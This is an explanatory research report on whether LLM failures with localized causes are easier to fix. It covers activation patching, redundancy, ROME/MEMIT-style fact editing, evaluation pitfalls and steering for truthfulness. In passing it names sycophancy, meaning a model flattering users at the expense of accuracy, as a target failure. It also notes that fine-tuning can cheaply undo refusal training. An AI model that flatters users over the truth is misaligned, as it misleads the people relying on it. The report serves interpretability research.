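# Localized and distributed causes of AI model failures, and how readily each can be fixed

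## What counts as a narrow or a spread-out cause, and what counts as a fix

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time by computing which piece is most likely to come next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models and fail in recognisable ways. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. Hallucination is stating something false or unsupported as fact in fluent text. Refusal is declining a request, which developers want when the request is dangerous but consider a failure when it is harmless.

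Some failures seem to have a localized cause, such as a few components of the network, a small set of training examples, or one reward signal. Others seem to have a distributed cause, which lies across many components, examples or signals, none of which accounts for the failure alone. This report tests the claim that developers can fix failures with localized causes more readily. The claim needs testing because a neural network doesn't come with a list of its parts and what each one does, and because both "localized" and "fix" have several meanings.

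### How a language model works

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Each of these components reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its result back, as Li and Subramani explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Because the components add to the total, researchers can ask how much each one contributed to the final answer.

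After its last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable, and a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes separately for each input. A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property of the model's behaviour varies, such as how readily it refuses requests.

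Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new, usually more selective, examples. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward signal scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

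### Three places where a cause can lie

A cause can be localized in the model's internals, where a few heads or MLP layers, or one direction, produce the failure. Researchers look for such a cause with ablation and steering. Ablation removes a component's or direction's contribution to see whether the behaviour depends on it, while steering adds or subtracts a direction as the model runs. Model editing makes a lasting change to one behaviour or fact by altering chosen weights, without full retraining.

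A cause can also lie in the training data, either in a few hundred bad examples or in a mild tendency that runs through billions of sentences. With data attribution, researchers try to estimate which training examples caused a given behaviour. The matching fix is to remove or correct those examples and retrain the model.

A failure's cause can also lie in the training objective, which defines what counts as a good output. The cause is localized if one reward signal is badly designed, and distributed if the failure comes from several signals combined, each harmless enough alone.

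The cause of a model's behavior can be narrow inside the network but spread out in training, or the reverse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, reports that in chat models a single direction is causally important for refusing harmful requests. Yet developers generally teach refusal with large and varied sets of examples, no one of which is responsible for it. In the reverse case, a company might add one reward signal for answers that users like and end up with a model that flatters them. Training on that signal has adjusted weights throughout the network, and deleting the signal afterwards leaves those weights as they are. An engineer who finds the mistake still has to retrain the model or go back to an older copy.

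Even within a model's internals, whether a behaviour looks localized or scattered can depend on the size of the components examined. Li and Subramani searched five models for circuits, small subsets of components responsible for a task, on six tasks including addition and science questions. They first treated each attention head and each whole MLP layer as one component, which gave between 234 and 1,188 components per model. With the better known of their two search methods, a median of 88.6% of the components in an example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. When they used individual neurons instead, the figure was 3.9%.

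### Sufficiency, necessity and redundancy

A part of a network is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it stops the behaviour. The standard experiment is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying a layer's activations from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run makes the model answer "Rome", those activations are sufficient to restore that answer. If replacing them in the Colosseum run with the Louvre activations stops the model from answering "Rome", the Colosseum activations are necessary to maintain it.

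If breaking a component stops a behaviour, it doesn't follow that restoring that component alone would bring the behaviour back, or vice versa. In a simplified version of Heimersheim and Nanda's example, suppose component C responds only when A and B are both working. Breaking either one stops the behaviour, but if both are broken, restoring just one does not bring it back. Now suppose C responds when either is working. Restoring one is then enough, and breaking only one changes nothing because the other still works.

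That second arrangement is redundancy, in which several parts can each produce the same behaviour. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the difficulty this creates with an example from philosophy. Two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still break without either one of the rocks, so a test that removes one rock at a time misses both causes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise concludes that if intervening on part of a network leaves the output unchanged, this does not show that the part played no causal role.

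Language models do show something like this. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect and partly make up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution, so it weakens the result of an ablation without usually hiding it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that the small model Pythia-1B also repaired the loss of many later heads, but imperfectly. There isn't always a backup to find. For *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the circuit for telling living things from lifeless ones in four models, repeated the search on what remained and recovered almost nothing. The search could have missed a backup made of very many small parts.

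Suppose we try to repair a wrong answer in two models by removing layers. In model A, the wrong token leads the right one by 3 logits. One layer adds 4 logits to that lead, and the rest of the model reduces it by 1. Removing that layer puts the right token ahead by 1. In model B, the wrong token leads by 15 logits, and ten layers contribute 1.5 each. Removing any one of them still leaves the wrong token ahead by 13.5, and removing all ten only produces a tie.

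The effects of model B's layers add up, so the layers are not redundant in the way the two rocks are. Anyone who measured logits instead of answers would see each layer's contribution of 1.5. Mueller thinks this additive pattern is more common in neural networks than redundancy. If so, causes should be somewhat easier to find, but model B is still no easier to repair one layer at a time.

The models in the example also differ in the size of the wrong token's lead. If model B had one more component that favoured the right token by 14 logits, the wrong token would lead by only 1. Removing any one of the ten layers would then flip the answer, even though all ten still contribute to the error. And if all ten write along the same direction in the residual stream, subtracting that direction once, after the last of them, removes their entire 15-logit contribution, so a distributed computation can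 still allow a localized intervention.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. Injecting eight directions into neutral runs recovered 98% of the shift in behaviour for the flattering variety of sycophancy, although no attention head was specific to that variety. Removing the same directions from sycophantic runs had an effect of under 7%, so the directions were sufficient for the behaviour but far from necessary.

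For these reasons, it is hard to show that a cause is either narrow or spread out. Finding a circuit that suffices does not show that it is the only one, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) documents structurally different but interchangeable circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a theorem to this effect, but the theorem assumes that the model contains two barely overlapping sets of connections with matching contributions, so it does not establish how often that happens. The results also depend on the choice of ablation. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with values from other runs.

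A search that finds no localized cause proves even less. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) acknowledges that its own unsuccessful search ruled out only the interventions it tried and did not establish a distributed mechanism. A failure described as distributed may have a localized cause that nobody has found yet. The standard of proof in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, seems about right. It requires that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search.

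### Five tests of a fix

A fix can change the running model, its weights, its training data or its reward. The answers to five questions determine how good any of these fixes is.

1. Does it work on the target case? The prompt that failed should now succeed. This is the least that anyone could ask.

2. Does it carry over to related cases? Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold only for the kind of prompts that went into the experiment. A subtler problem appears in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), where restoring a component along a direction helped on new questions, but the researchers recomputed that direction for every case from a clean version of the same question. They had not shown that one unchanging direction would do the job. A model in use has no clean version to copy from, so a practical repair needs the unchanging kind.

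3. Does it have few side effects? Removing a part may stop the failure and damage something else. When Li and Subramani ablated the circuit for one task, accuracy on that task fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than it did when they ablated the circuits for other tasks. (Their second search method gave 5.4 points.) Those circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which apparently serve nearly everything. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but those are the circuits that change from one example to the next.

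4. Does it last through later training? Developers keep training their models, and users fine-tune open ones. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to machinery that already exists, and that further fine-tuning can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

5. Does it arrive quickly? Steering needs no retraining at all, while a fault in the pretraining data may have to wait for the next model. Speed does not always depend on knowing the cause, though. A company can put back last week's version of a model without any idea what went wrong with this week's.

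A fix can pass one of these tests and fail another. Steering may be ready within hours but spoil unrelated answers, whereas retraining that holds up well may take months. So calling a failure "more readily fixed" requires stating which test the fix passed.

### Narrow failures tend to get narrow tests

The main difficulty in comparing the two kinds of failure is that researchers seldom test their fixes in the same way. Suppose a model names the wrong city for one museum and also flatters its users. Someone correcting the museum error will probably check the corrected sentence, some rewordings and a handful of related facts. To test a fix for the flattery, researchers have to check how the model responds to poems, business plans, political opinions and medical worries, from both polite and angry users. The museum fix can easily score higher even if the two fixes are equally good, because its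 test covers far fewer situations.

The choice of what to study adds to this. Sharkey and colleagues use the term "streetlight interpretability" for researchers' habit of picking tasks that are simple to define and trace, which they say gives a misleading impression of how hard the same work would be on an arbitrary behaviour. The successes therefore come disproportionately from failures that were bound to look simple.

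If a failure is called "localized" because changing one place restores the right answer, then it is almost true by definition that localized failures can be fixed by changing one place. That claim is empirical only if the repair differs from the experiment used to classify the failure.

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) avoids the first of these problems by applying the same test to every failure. The researchers made trivial changes to each of 677 school-level maths problems, swapping the characters' names or writing "5 dollars" for "$5". Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters got the original right and the altered version wrong in 28.8% to 45.1% of cases. For 60 such failures in each model, the researchers patched in activations from the original problem, one layer at a time. This corrected the answer in 43 of the 60 failures for Llama-3-8B, 3 for Mistral-7B and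 none for Qwen2.5-7B. They called Llama's failures localized, Mistral's distributed and Qwen's "entangled", another spread-out kind in which MLP layers matter more than attention.

Steering with an average correction fixed 27 of 222 failures in Llama (12.2%), 14 of 195 in Qwen (7.2%) and 16 of 305 in Mistral (5.2%). Fine-tuning a few selected layers gave nearly the same figures. The models rank in the order expected from the claim.

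Still, this support is weak. Each kind of failure comes from a single model, so any other difference between Llama and the other two models could explain the result, and the gap between Llama and Qwen is small enough that it could be due to chance. The recovery figures count only problems that the models had been getting wrong, so they don't measure how the steering affected answers that were already right. More strikingly, few of the Llama failures were repaired even though they were labeled localized. Patching fixed 72% of the Llama failures in the diagnostic sample when it could copy the right activations for each problem, while the repairs, which had to work without those activations, fixed 12%.

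The labels themselves are also questionable. In the same study, Han and colleagues switched off the attention part of one layer at a time. With 32 layers to try, this would likely correct a few failures by chance, but in 27 of Mistral's 60 supposedly distributed failures, switching off attention in a single layer was enough to restore the right answer.

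## Editing single facts inside a model

If narrow causes make failures easy to fix, a single outdated fact should be the easiest to fix. For example, a language model whose training data ends in 2023 completes "The president of the United States is" with "Joe Biden". The correction fits in one sentence, and researchers can use a family of model-editing methods called locate-then-edit to find weights that matter for the answer and change them.

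This family of methods began with ROME in 2022 and MEMIT in 2023. Both fail badly over long series of edits, but most later methods reuse their central formula, so the formula is worth explaining in detail.

### How causal tracing looks for a fact

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact, using a version of activation patching called causal tracing. For the president example, it would go like this:

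1. The model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save every activation.
2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "United States" and run the model again. It can no longer tell which country the sentence is about, so "Joe Biden" becomes much less probable.
3. They keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. If "Joe Biden" becomes probable again, that activation was enough to bring the answer back.

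Repeating the third step for every token and layer maps the places where it can bring back the answer. Meng and colleagues found two regions. The first was in the late layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to output its answer there. The second was in the MLPs of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject (here "States"). They concluded that these MLPs retrieve the model's stored facts about the subject.

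This is a test of sufficiency only, and later experiments found that tracing is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit.

### The ROME update

An MLP layer contains two main weight matrices. The first produces a list of numbers called the key, and the second turns the key into the layer's output, called the value. ROME treats the second matrix as a lookup table in which the key for "United States" retrieves facts about the United States. It changes the matrix as follows:

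W′ = W + r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where r = v − Wk

- W is the second weight matrix of the chosen layer, and W′ is that matrix after the edit.
- k is the key that reaches W at the last token of the subject, "States".
- v is the value that W should return for this key. Researchers find it by adjusting the layer's output, step by step, until the rest of the model writes "Donald Trump".
- r is the gap between v and what the layer returns now.
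- C is a matrix that summarises the keys from a large sample of ordinary text. It records how heavily those keys use each direction. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

The change is a single column, r, multiplied by a single row. The product is a rank-one matrix, hence the method's name. The row determines how strongly each key triggers the correction r.

Suppose keys had two numbers instead of thousands, and k, the key for "United States", were (1, 1). Suppose ordinary text also used the first direction four times as heavily as the second, so that C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1), kᵀC⁻¹k is 1.25, and the row is (0.2, 0.8). The key for "United States" triggers 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 times the correction, so the layer now returns exactly v, which the later layers turn into "Donald Trump". A key at (1, 0), along the heavily used direction,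 triggers only 0.2 of the correction, while a key at (0, 1) triggers 0.8 of it. ROME therefore partly protects existing knowledge by pushing the change into directions that ordinary text rarely uses.

### Spreading the change over several layers

ROME inserts one fact into one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng et al., 2023) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads the change across several consecutive layers, usually layers 4 to 8 in Llama-3-8B. For each fact, MEMIT calculates what the last of these layers should output. The first layer then makes a fifth of the required change, the next makes a quarter of what remains, the next a third, and so on, so that each supplies about a fifth of the total.

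Within a layer, the change is R Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹, where K holds the keys of all the new facts side by side and R holds their gaps. ROME's formula insists on reaching v exactly. MEMIT's formula balances the new facts against the old ones. In the two-number example it would close about 56% of the gap and disturb the other keys correspondingly less. (In practice, researchers set this balance with a weighting constant.)

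So even the narrowest failure gets a repair that covers five layers. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) suspected that different facts depend on different layers and that editing a fixed range changes too much. Their editor, *HiEdit*, uses a small trained network to choose the layers for each fact. It changed only half of the layers per edit and still scored 8.48% better on average than RLEdit, the editor it builds on.

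### What an edit reaches

Edits usually work on the prompt they target. AlphaEdit, a 2025 relative of MEMIT, confines each change to directions that existing keys hardly use. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, used it to make 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. By the usual measure, the edited model then got 98.6% of the edited prompts right. Edits are also quick, taking AlphaEdit about 16 seconds each in their tests and some newer editors a tenth of a second or less.

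Results are much worse on related questions. In the same experiment, AlphaEdit's score dropped to 36.9% when questions about the edited facts were reworded.

A fact also has consequences, which researchers call ripple effects. If Donald Trump is president, then the president of the United States was born in New York, not in Scranton, Pennsylvania. But the procedure chooses v only to make the model write "Donald Trump" after one prompt, without checking that v also leads to the right birthplace. A question in the reverse direction, such as which office Donald Trump holds, has a different subject and therefore a different key, which the edit was not designed to match.

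Multi-hop questions test whether a model can combine an edited fact with others it knows. Jung and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each answered about 8% of these questions correctly after being edited with AlphaEdit. With GLIME, the team's own method, the scores were 16.8% for Qwen and 18.4% for Llama. On multiple-choice questions with four options, one of which was the old answer, Qwen edited with AlphaEdit scored 19.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

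Some of these failures happen because the edit itself failed. Figures in *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) help to separate failed edits from new facts that the model could state but not use. After editing with the paper's method, a model correctly stated 54.1% of the new facts and correctly answered 24.2% of the two-step questions that relied on one. Before editing, it had correctly answered 69.1% of such questions from its original knowledge. If it could use new facts as well as old ones, it should have correctly answered about 37% (54.1% of 69.1%) after editing. The 13-point shortfall is a rough measure of the facts it could state but not use.

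Changing several facts about the same subject creates a further problem. A language model reads from left to right, so at "States" in "United States" it has the same key whether the sentence continues "has as its president" or "has as its capital". One matrix cannot return two different values for one key. MEMIT-Merge, an adaptation of MEMIT, looks for a single value that lets the model complete all the new sentences correctly. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that such edits work in the original wording but often fail when a user asks for the fact in an instruction.

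When a fact stood alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept the answer until the fact's value had been moved by a distance of about 92.9. When several facts shared a subject, that margin shrank to 23.3. Rewording the question moved the layer's output by 26.1 on average, slightly more than the smaller margin, so rewording alone could make the model lose the answer.

Part of the blame falls on C, the matrix meant to protect other knowledge. In the two-number example, C made the edit most sensitive to the direction that ordinary text seldom uses. If a new wording shifts the key in that direction, the output moves a long way. Replacing C with a neutral matrix, which treats all directions alike, cut the average movement to 17.4. The researchers combined this replacement with training on varied wordings in a method called RoSE. It raised success on instruction-style questions from 75.5% with MEMIT-Merge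 to 86.7%, while the score on unrelated facts slipped only from 63.8% to 63.3%. (The unedited model already got 26.0% of the edited questions right.)

RoSE made less difference on messier facts. For details about one person taken from long conversations, the unedited model scored 11.3 out of 100 on answer overlap, MEMIT-Merge scored 15.9, and RoSE scored 21.9.

### When the edited model has to write its own answer

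The 98.6% for AlphaEdit was measured with teacher forcing, the usual method, in which the evaluator supplies the correct answer one token at a time and checks the model's prediction for each next token. To test "Donald Trump", the evaluator checks whether the model predicts "Donald", then feeds it "Donald" and checks for "Trump", even if the model would have begun with "Joe". This gives the model help that a real user would not provide. Yang and colleagues made this criticism in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) and proposed that evaluators let edited models generate their answers freely.

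Jung and colleagues scored the same edited models both ways. AlphaEdit's success on the edited prompts fell from 91.2% to 60.4% in Llama and from 98.6% to 20.1% in Qwen. GLIME's success fell less, from 93.7% to 83.0% in Llama and from 95.8% to 77.2% in Qwen. But on ZsRE, a widely used set of factual questions, GLIME's success in Qwen fell from 94.8% to 41.7%.

Li and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the model generated text until it stopped on its own and GPT-4.1 judged whether the whole answer was correct. After 1,000 ZsRE edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 18.7% and MEMIT 0.1%. When they weakened one part of their method, models often gave the new answer and then immediately went back to the old one. Teacher forcing would miss that error because it doesn't score anything after the answer.

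### Why thousands of edits damage a model

The two-number example also shows how edits interfere with one another. Each edit slightly changes what the layer returns for other keys, and the damage depends heavily on whether successive edits shift the output in the same direction. Suppose every edit shifts the output for some unrelated fact by 1% of a normal correction. After 2,000 edits, shifts that all point the same way would add up to 20 full corrections, enough to ruin that fact. Shifts in random directions would largely cancel out and typically amount to about 0.45 of a correction.

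*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared making up to 10,000 edits one at a time with making them in a single batch. After about 2,000 sequential edits with either AlphaEdit or MEMIT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost the edited facts and became much worse at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits.

One proposed explanation for the gap is a difference in how large the edited weights can become. If each edit protects only the model's original knowledge, as in MEMIT, the theoretical limit on their size rises in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit also protects the keys of earlier edits, as in AlphaEdit, the limit rises only with the logarithm of that number. If all the edits are made together in a batch, the limit stays constant. These limits describe worst cases, but the measured growth of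 the weights followed the same order.

Editing facts one at a time can also produce the same result as editing them in a batch. Liu and colleagues proved this by adding a term that subtracts the effect of earlier edits on the output for the new fact's key. Without this term, each edit adds its full correction on top of that effect. The results match exactly only when researchers edit one layer or give each layer an independent target. MEMIT usually edits several layers without independent targets, since a change in layer 4 alters the keys that reach layer 5.

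With this correction, MEMIT in Qwen3-8B still had a success rate of 91.3% after 10,000 edits on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts that researchers use because a model can't already know them. The model scored 70.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 72.5% after 1,000 edits. However, only 49.0% of edits carried over to new wordings, and the score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was 8.8%. That score was already only 11.3% after 1,000 edits. Taken at face value, these results show that the method prevented collapse but didn't limit its changes to the intended facts.

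*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that edits all push in the same direction. Its method, StableEdit, computes each change from a gradient, the direction in which the layer's output must move to make the new answer more probable. Each gradient combines a part common to all edits with a part specific to one fact. StableEdit subtracts a running average of the gradients and rescales what remains. This removes much of the common part, so successive changes point in nearly unrelated directions. The supporting proof assumes that the pattern of gradients changes more and more slowly as editing continues, which the researchers could check only indirectly.

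StableEdit scored 90.6% on ZsRE in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 20,000 edits, made 100 at a time, and still scored 72.4% on another dataset after 500,000. In its own ablation, removing the normalisation cut its success rate in Mistral-7B from 78.9% to 39.13%, which Ma and colleagues describe as a dramatic collapse. But the unedited model had scored 39.14%, and almost the same on the other measures, so the edits had apparently stopped having any effect rather than damaging the model.

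### How far the 2026 results can be trusted

Many recent results look similar until one compares how the researchers scored them. All the figures below are for ZsRE.

| Method | Model | Edits | Scoring | Edited question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | New answer must be the most probable | 90.9% | 84.5% |
| StableEdit | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20,000 | Probably teacher forcing | 90.6% | 88.4% |
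| GLIME | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 743 | Free generation, matched against the answer text | 67.0% | 59.8% |
| EtCon | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | Free generation, judged by GPT-4.1 | 73.5% | 63.1% |
| EtCon | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3,000 | Free generation, judged by GPT-4.1 | 58.2% | 48.7% |

The claims of stability over the longest sequences of edits come from the easier tests. The batch-equivalent MEMIT test explicitly counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer the highest probability. The unedited model's scores suggest that StableEdit was also given an easier test. Ma and colleagues reported that an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 36.8% on the new ZsRE answers, while Li and colleagues reported 2.8% for the same model. The two groups may have used different questions, but a gap that large almost certainly comes from the scoring. StableEdit may well do better than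 older editors under free generation too, but its 90.6% can't be compared with EtCon's 73.5%.

Even studies that let the edited model generate freely can score its answers differently. AlphaEdit scored 53.8% on ZsRE when Jung and colleagues matched answers against the expected text, and 18.7% under the stricter judging by Li and colleagues. Their models and numbers of edits differed somewhat, so scoring may not account for the whole difference.

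EtCon, Li and colleagues' method, works in two stages. The first fine-tunes selected MLP layers on the new fact and limits how far each update can move the model's probabilities. In the second, which they call consolidation, the model writes complete answers, and reinforcement learning rewards those that are correct, tidy and consistent.

The first stage alone raised the success rate of CounterFact edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct only from 0.6% to 3.3%. Consolidation then raised it to 67.1%. But consolidation by reinforcement learning also needs the edit. On ZsRE, reinforcement learning without an edit raised the score only from 2.8% to 5.2%, probably because it can reward only answers that the model sometimes produces, and an unedited model almost never produces the new one.

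Consolidation doesn't repair damage from bad edits. After 1,000 edits on a third dataset, QAEdit, AlphaEdit had damaged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct so badly that it scored zero on a test of conversational question answering, and it still scored zero after consolidation. EtCon itself kept most general scores close to those of the original model, but Llama's answers to unrelated questions still got worse, with their score on ZsRE falling from 38.6% to 30.2%.

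In the same study, Li and colleagues tested directly whether a narrow change is better by running EtCon's first stage on Qwen twice, once changing only the selected MLP layers and once changing all the weights. After consolidation, the narrow version stated 75.1% of the new facts correctly, against 47.3% for the broad one, but it did slightly worse on unrelated facts (32.3% against 35.8%) and on general ability. The researchers attribute its advantage on new facts to efficient use of a limited number of training steps. If so, the facts need not be stored in the selected layers.

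### A fact that the model can state but not use

GLIME separates these two abilities most clearly. Alongside each edit, it trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers to ordinary requests unrelated to the edited facts. When Jung and colleagues left out this general training, the model still stated 82.6% of the edited facts correctly in free generation, compared with 83.0% for the full method, but its score on multiple-choice questions about those facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. A test of only the edited sentences would have found almost nothing wrong. The multiple-choice score is so far below chance that the model may have partly lost the ability to handle such questions in general.

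LightEdit, a method from Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, corrects facts without looking for where the model stores them. It keeps the new facts as text outside the model. For each question, a small separate model picks out any relevant facts and adds them to the prompt. LightEdit also makes the first token of the old answer less probable. If no stored fact is relevant, the original model answers as usual.

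In a series of ZsRE edits, LightEdit scored 95.4% on the edited questions, 94.8% on rewordings and 99.7% on unrelated questions. AlphaEdit scored 91.4%, 57.3% and 37.9%. On the edited questions, ROME scored 4.2% and MEMIT scored 0%. These scores are probably inflated too, since the unedited model already gave 28.5% of the new answers, but all the methods were tested on the same questions.

LightEdit's advantage suggests that outdated facts are easy to correct mainly because the correction is easy to state. A sentence in the prompt can specify the correction as well as a change to layer 5 can, with fewer side effects. Locating the fact shows researchers where to insert "Donald Trump", and the insertion usually works on the prompt they chose. A fix would also have to update the model's answer about the president's birthplace, still work after a few thousand more edits, and leave other answers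 unchanged. So far, editing a narrow target has not guaranteed any of these results.

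## Does the place where information is found predict where a change works?

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's default layer from the early-to-middle layers because causal tracing, averaged over many facts, pointed there. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the default is layer 6. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing an individual fact also shows the best layer to edit for that fact. If it does, a fact traced to layer 17 should be better edited there than in layer 6.

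### Tracing and editing the same facts

The researchers used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, so that there was stored information to locate. They compared two measurements at each of nine layers. The tracing effect is the share of the right answer's lost probability that returns when they restore the clean activations around that layer. The rewrite score is the rise in the new, false answer's probability after an edit at that layer, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.9 gains 0.7 out of a possible 0.8, so it scores 87.5%.

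Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but editing those layers still worked. At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were very slightly harder to rewrite (correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores the choice of layer and the tracing effect explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points to what the layer already explained.

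That comparison is less decisive than it looks because ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which left hardly any failures for tracing to predict. The choice of layer probably explains variation in the score mainly because edits to the last layer work poorly. Edits failed more often when tested on reworded prompts. On that test, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and adding tracing raised this only to 30.3%.

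The result also held in GPT2-XL, on ZsRE questions, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero. It even held for the 74 facts that best fit the idea of a localized cause, because their tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added only 0.2 points to the prediction of where ROME could rewrite these facts.

Tracing may be poorly suited to predicting how well a false answer can be inserted, so Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks. The table shows how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could explain when fine-tuning five neighbouring layers, the method with the strongest link to tracing.

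| What the edit had to achieve | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Bring back the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Erase the true answer | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Make the true answer more probable | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Force the true answer even though noise hides the subject | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The last task, called fact forcing, is the only one with a noticeable link between where tracing finds information and where an edit works. It copies causal tracing almost exactly, with the same noisy prompt and the same aim of recovering the true answer. Nobody needs such an edit in practice, and even here, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than following the tracing results.

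Tracing was more useful for choosing the position in the sentence. ROME works better on average when it changes the MLP output at the last token of the subject, the position tracing had indicated.

### How an edit overrides a fact stored elsewhere

An edit can work in a layer that doesn't hold the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that this is because a change in one layer can override information from earlier or later layers.

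Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 6 logits in favour of "Joe Biden", and ROME edits layer 6. ROME doesn't need to know about those later layers. It adjusts layer 6's output until the model writes "Donald Trump", which automatically makes that output strong enough to outweigh them. If that output ends up adding 9 logits for "Donald Trump", the new answer wins by 3. Layers 16 to 20 may still push for "Joe Biden" exactly as before. (This is a simplification, because a change in layer 6 also alters what the later layers read.)

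Hase and colleagues hypothesize that many layers could hold a given fact, and that training happens to put it in some of them. But they note that layers aren't interchangeable and that swapping them badly damages a model, so it ought to matter where information enters.

The override idea fits a more recent result from diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing across whole ranges of layers rather than for individual facts. The correlation between the two was 0.98 in one such model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. Tracing effects in Dream declined after the early-to-middle layers, but edits kept working over a much wider range.

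The best layer to edit also depends on how the edit is tested. Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit to one fact disturbed the model's general description of the same subject, for example whether changing the country an island belongs to also made the model treat the island as a university campus. Edits to later layers generally did less of this damage, whereas edits to earlier layers mostly got better rewrite and rewording scores. Knowing where the model stores a fact doesn't tell an editor which of these results matters more.

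### Random attention heads that make a model truthful

A defender of localization could blame causal tracing and look for a better method. Researchers often judge such methods by whether a change at the chosen location works. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how much such success proves about localization in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*

One study repeated a well-known example of steering, inference-time intervention (ITI), which makes a model more truthful. It used Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

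ITI locates truthfulness with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a component's activations. Each probe classifies answers as truthful or false using the activations of a single head. ITI picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and, as the model generates text, shifts each head's output in the direction from the average false answer to the average truthful one. Wang and Veitch multiplied a truthfulness score by an informativeness score, because a model that never gives a definite answer can be truthful without being useful.

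At first, location seemed to matter a great deal. Steering the 16 located heads worked clearly better than steering 16 random sets of the same size, which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

However, ITI calculates its steering direction from the same activations that the probes use. If a head's probe is inaccurate, its steering direction will probably be mostly noise. Steering at that head could then fail because the direction is bad, even if the head would be a good place to intervene.

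To remove this problem, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each location. Each edit was a small LoRA update that acted only through the chosen heads and made truthful answers more probable relative to false ones. For comparison, they trained an update that could act through the attention heads in every layer. This stood in for aligning the whole model, and it did far better than ITI.

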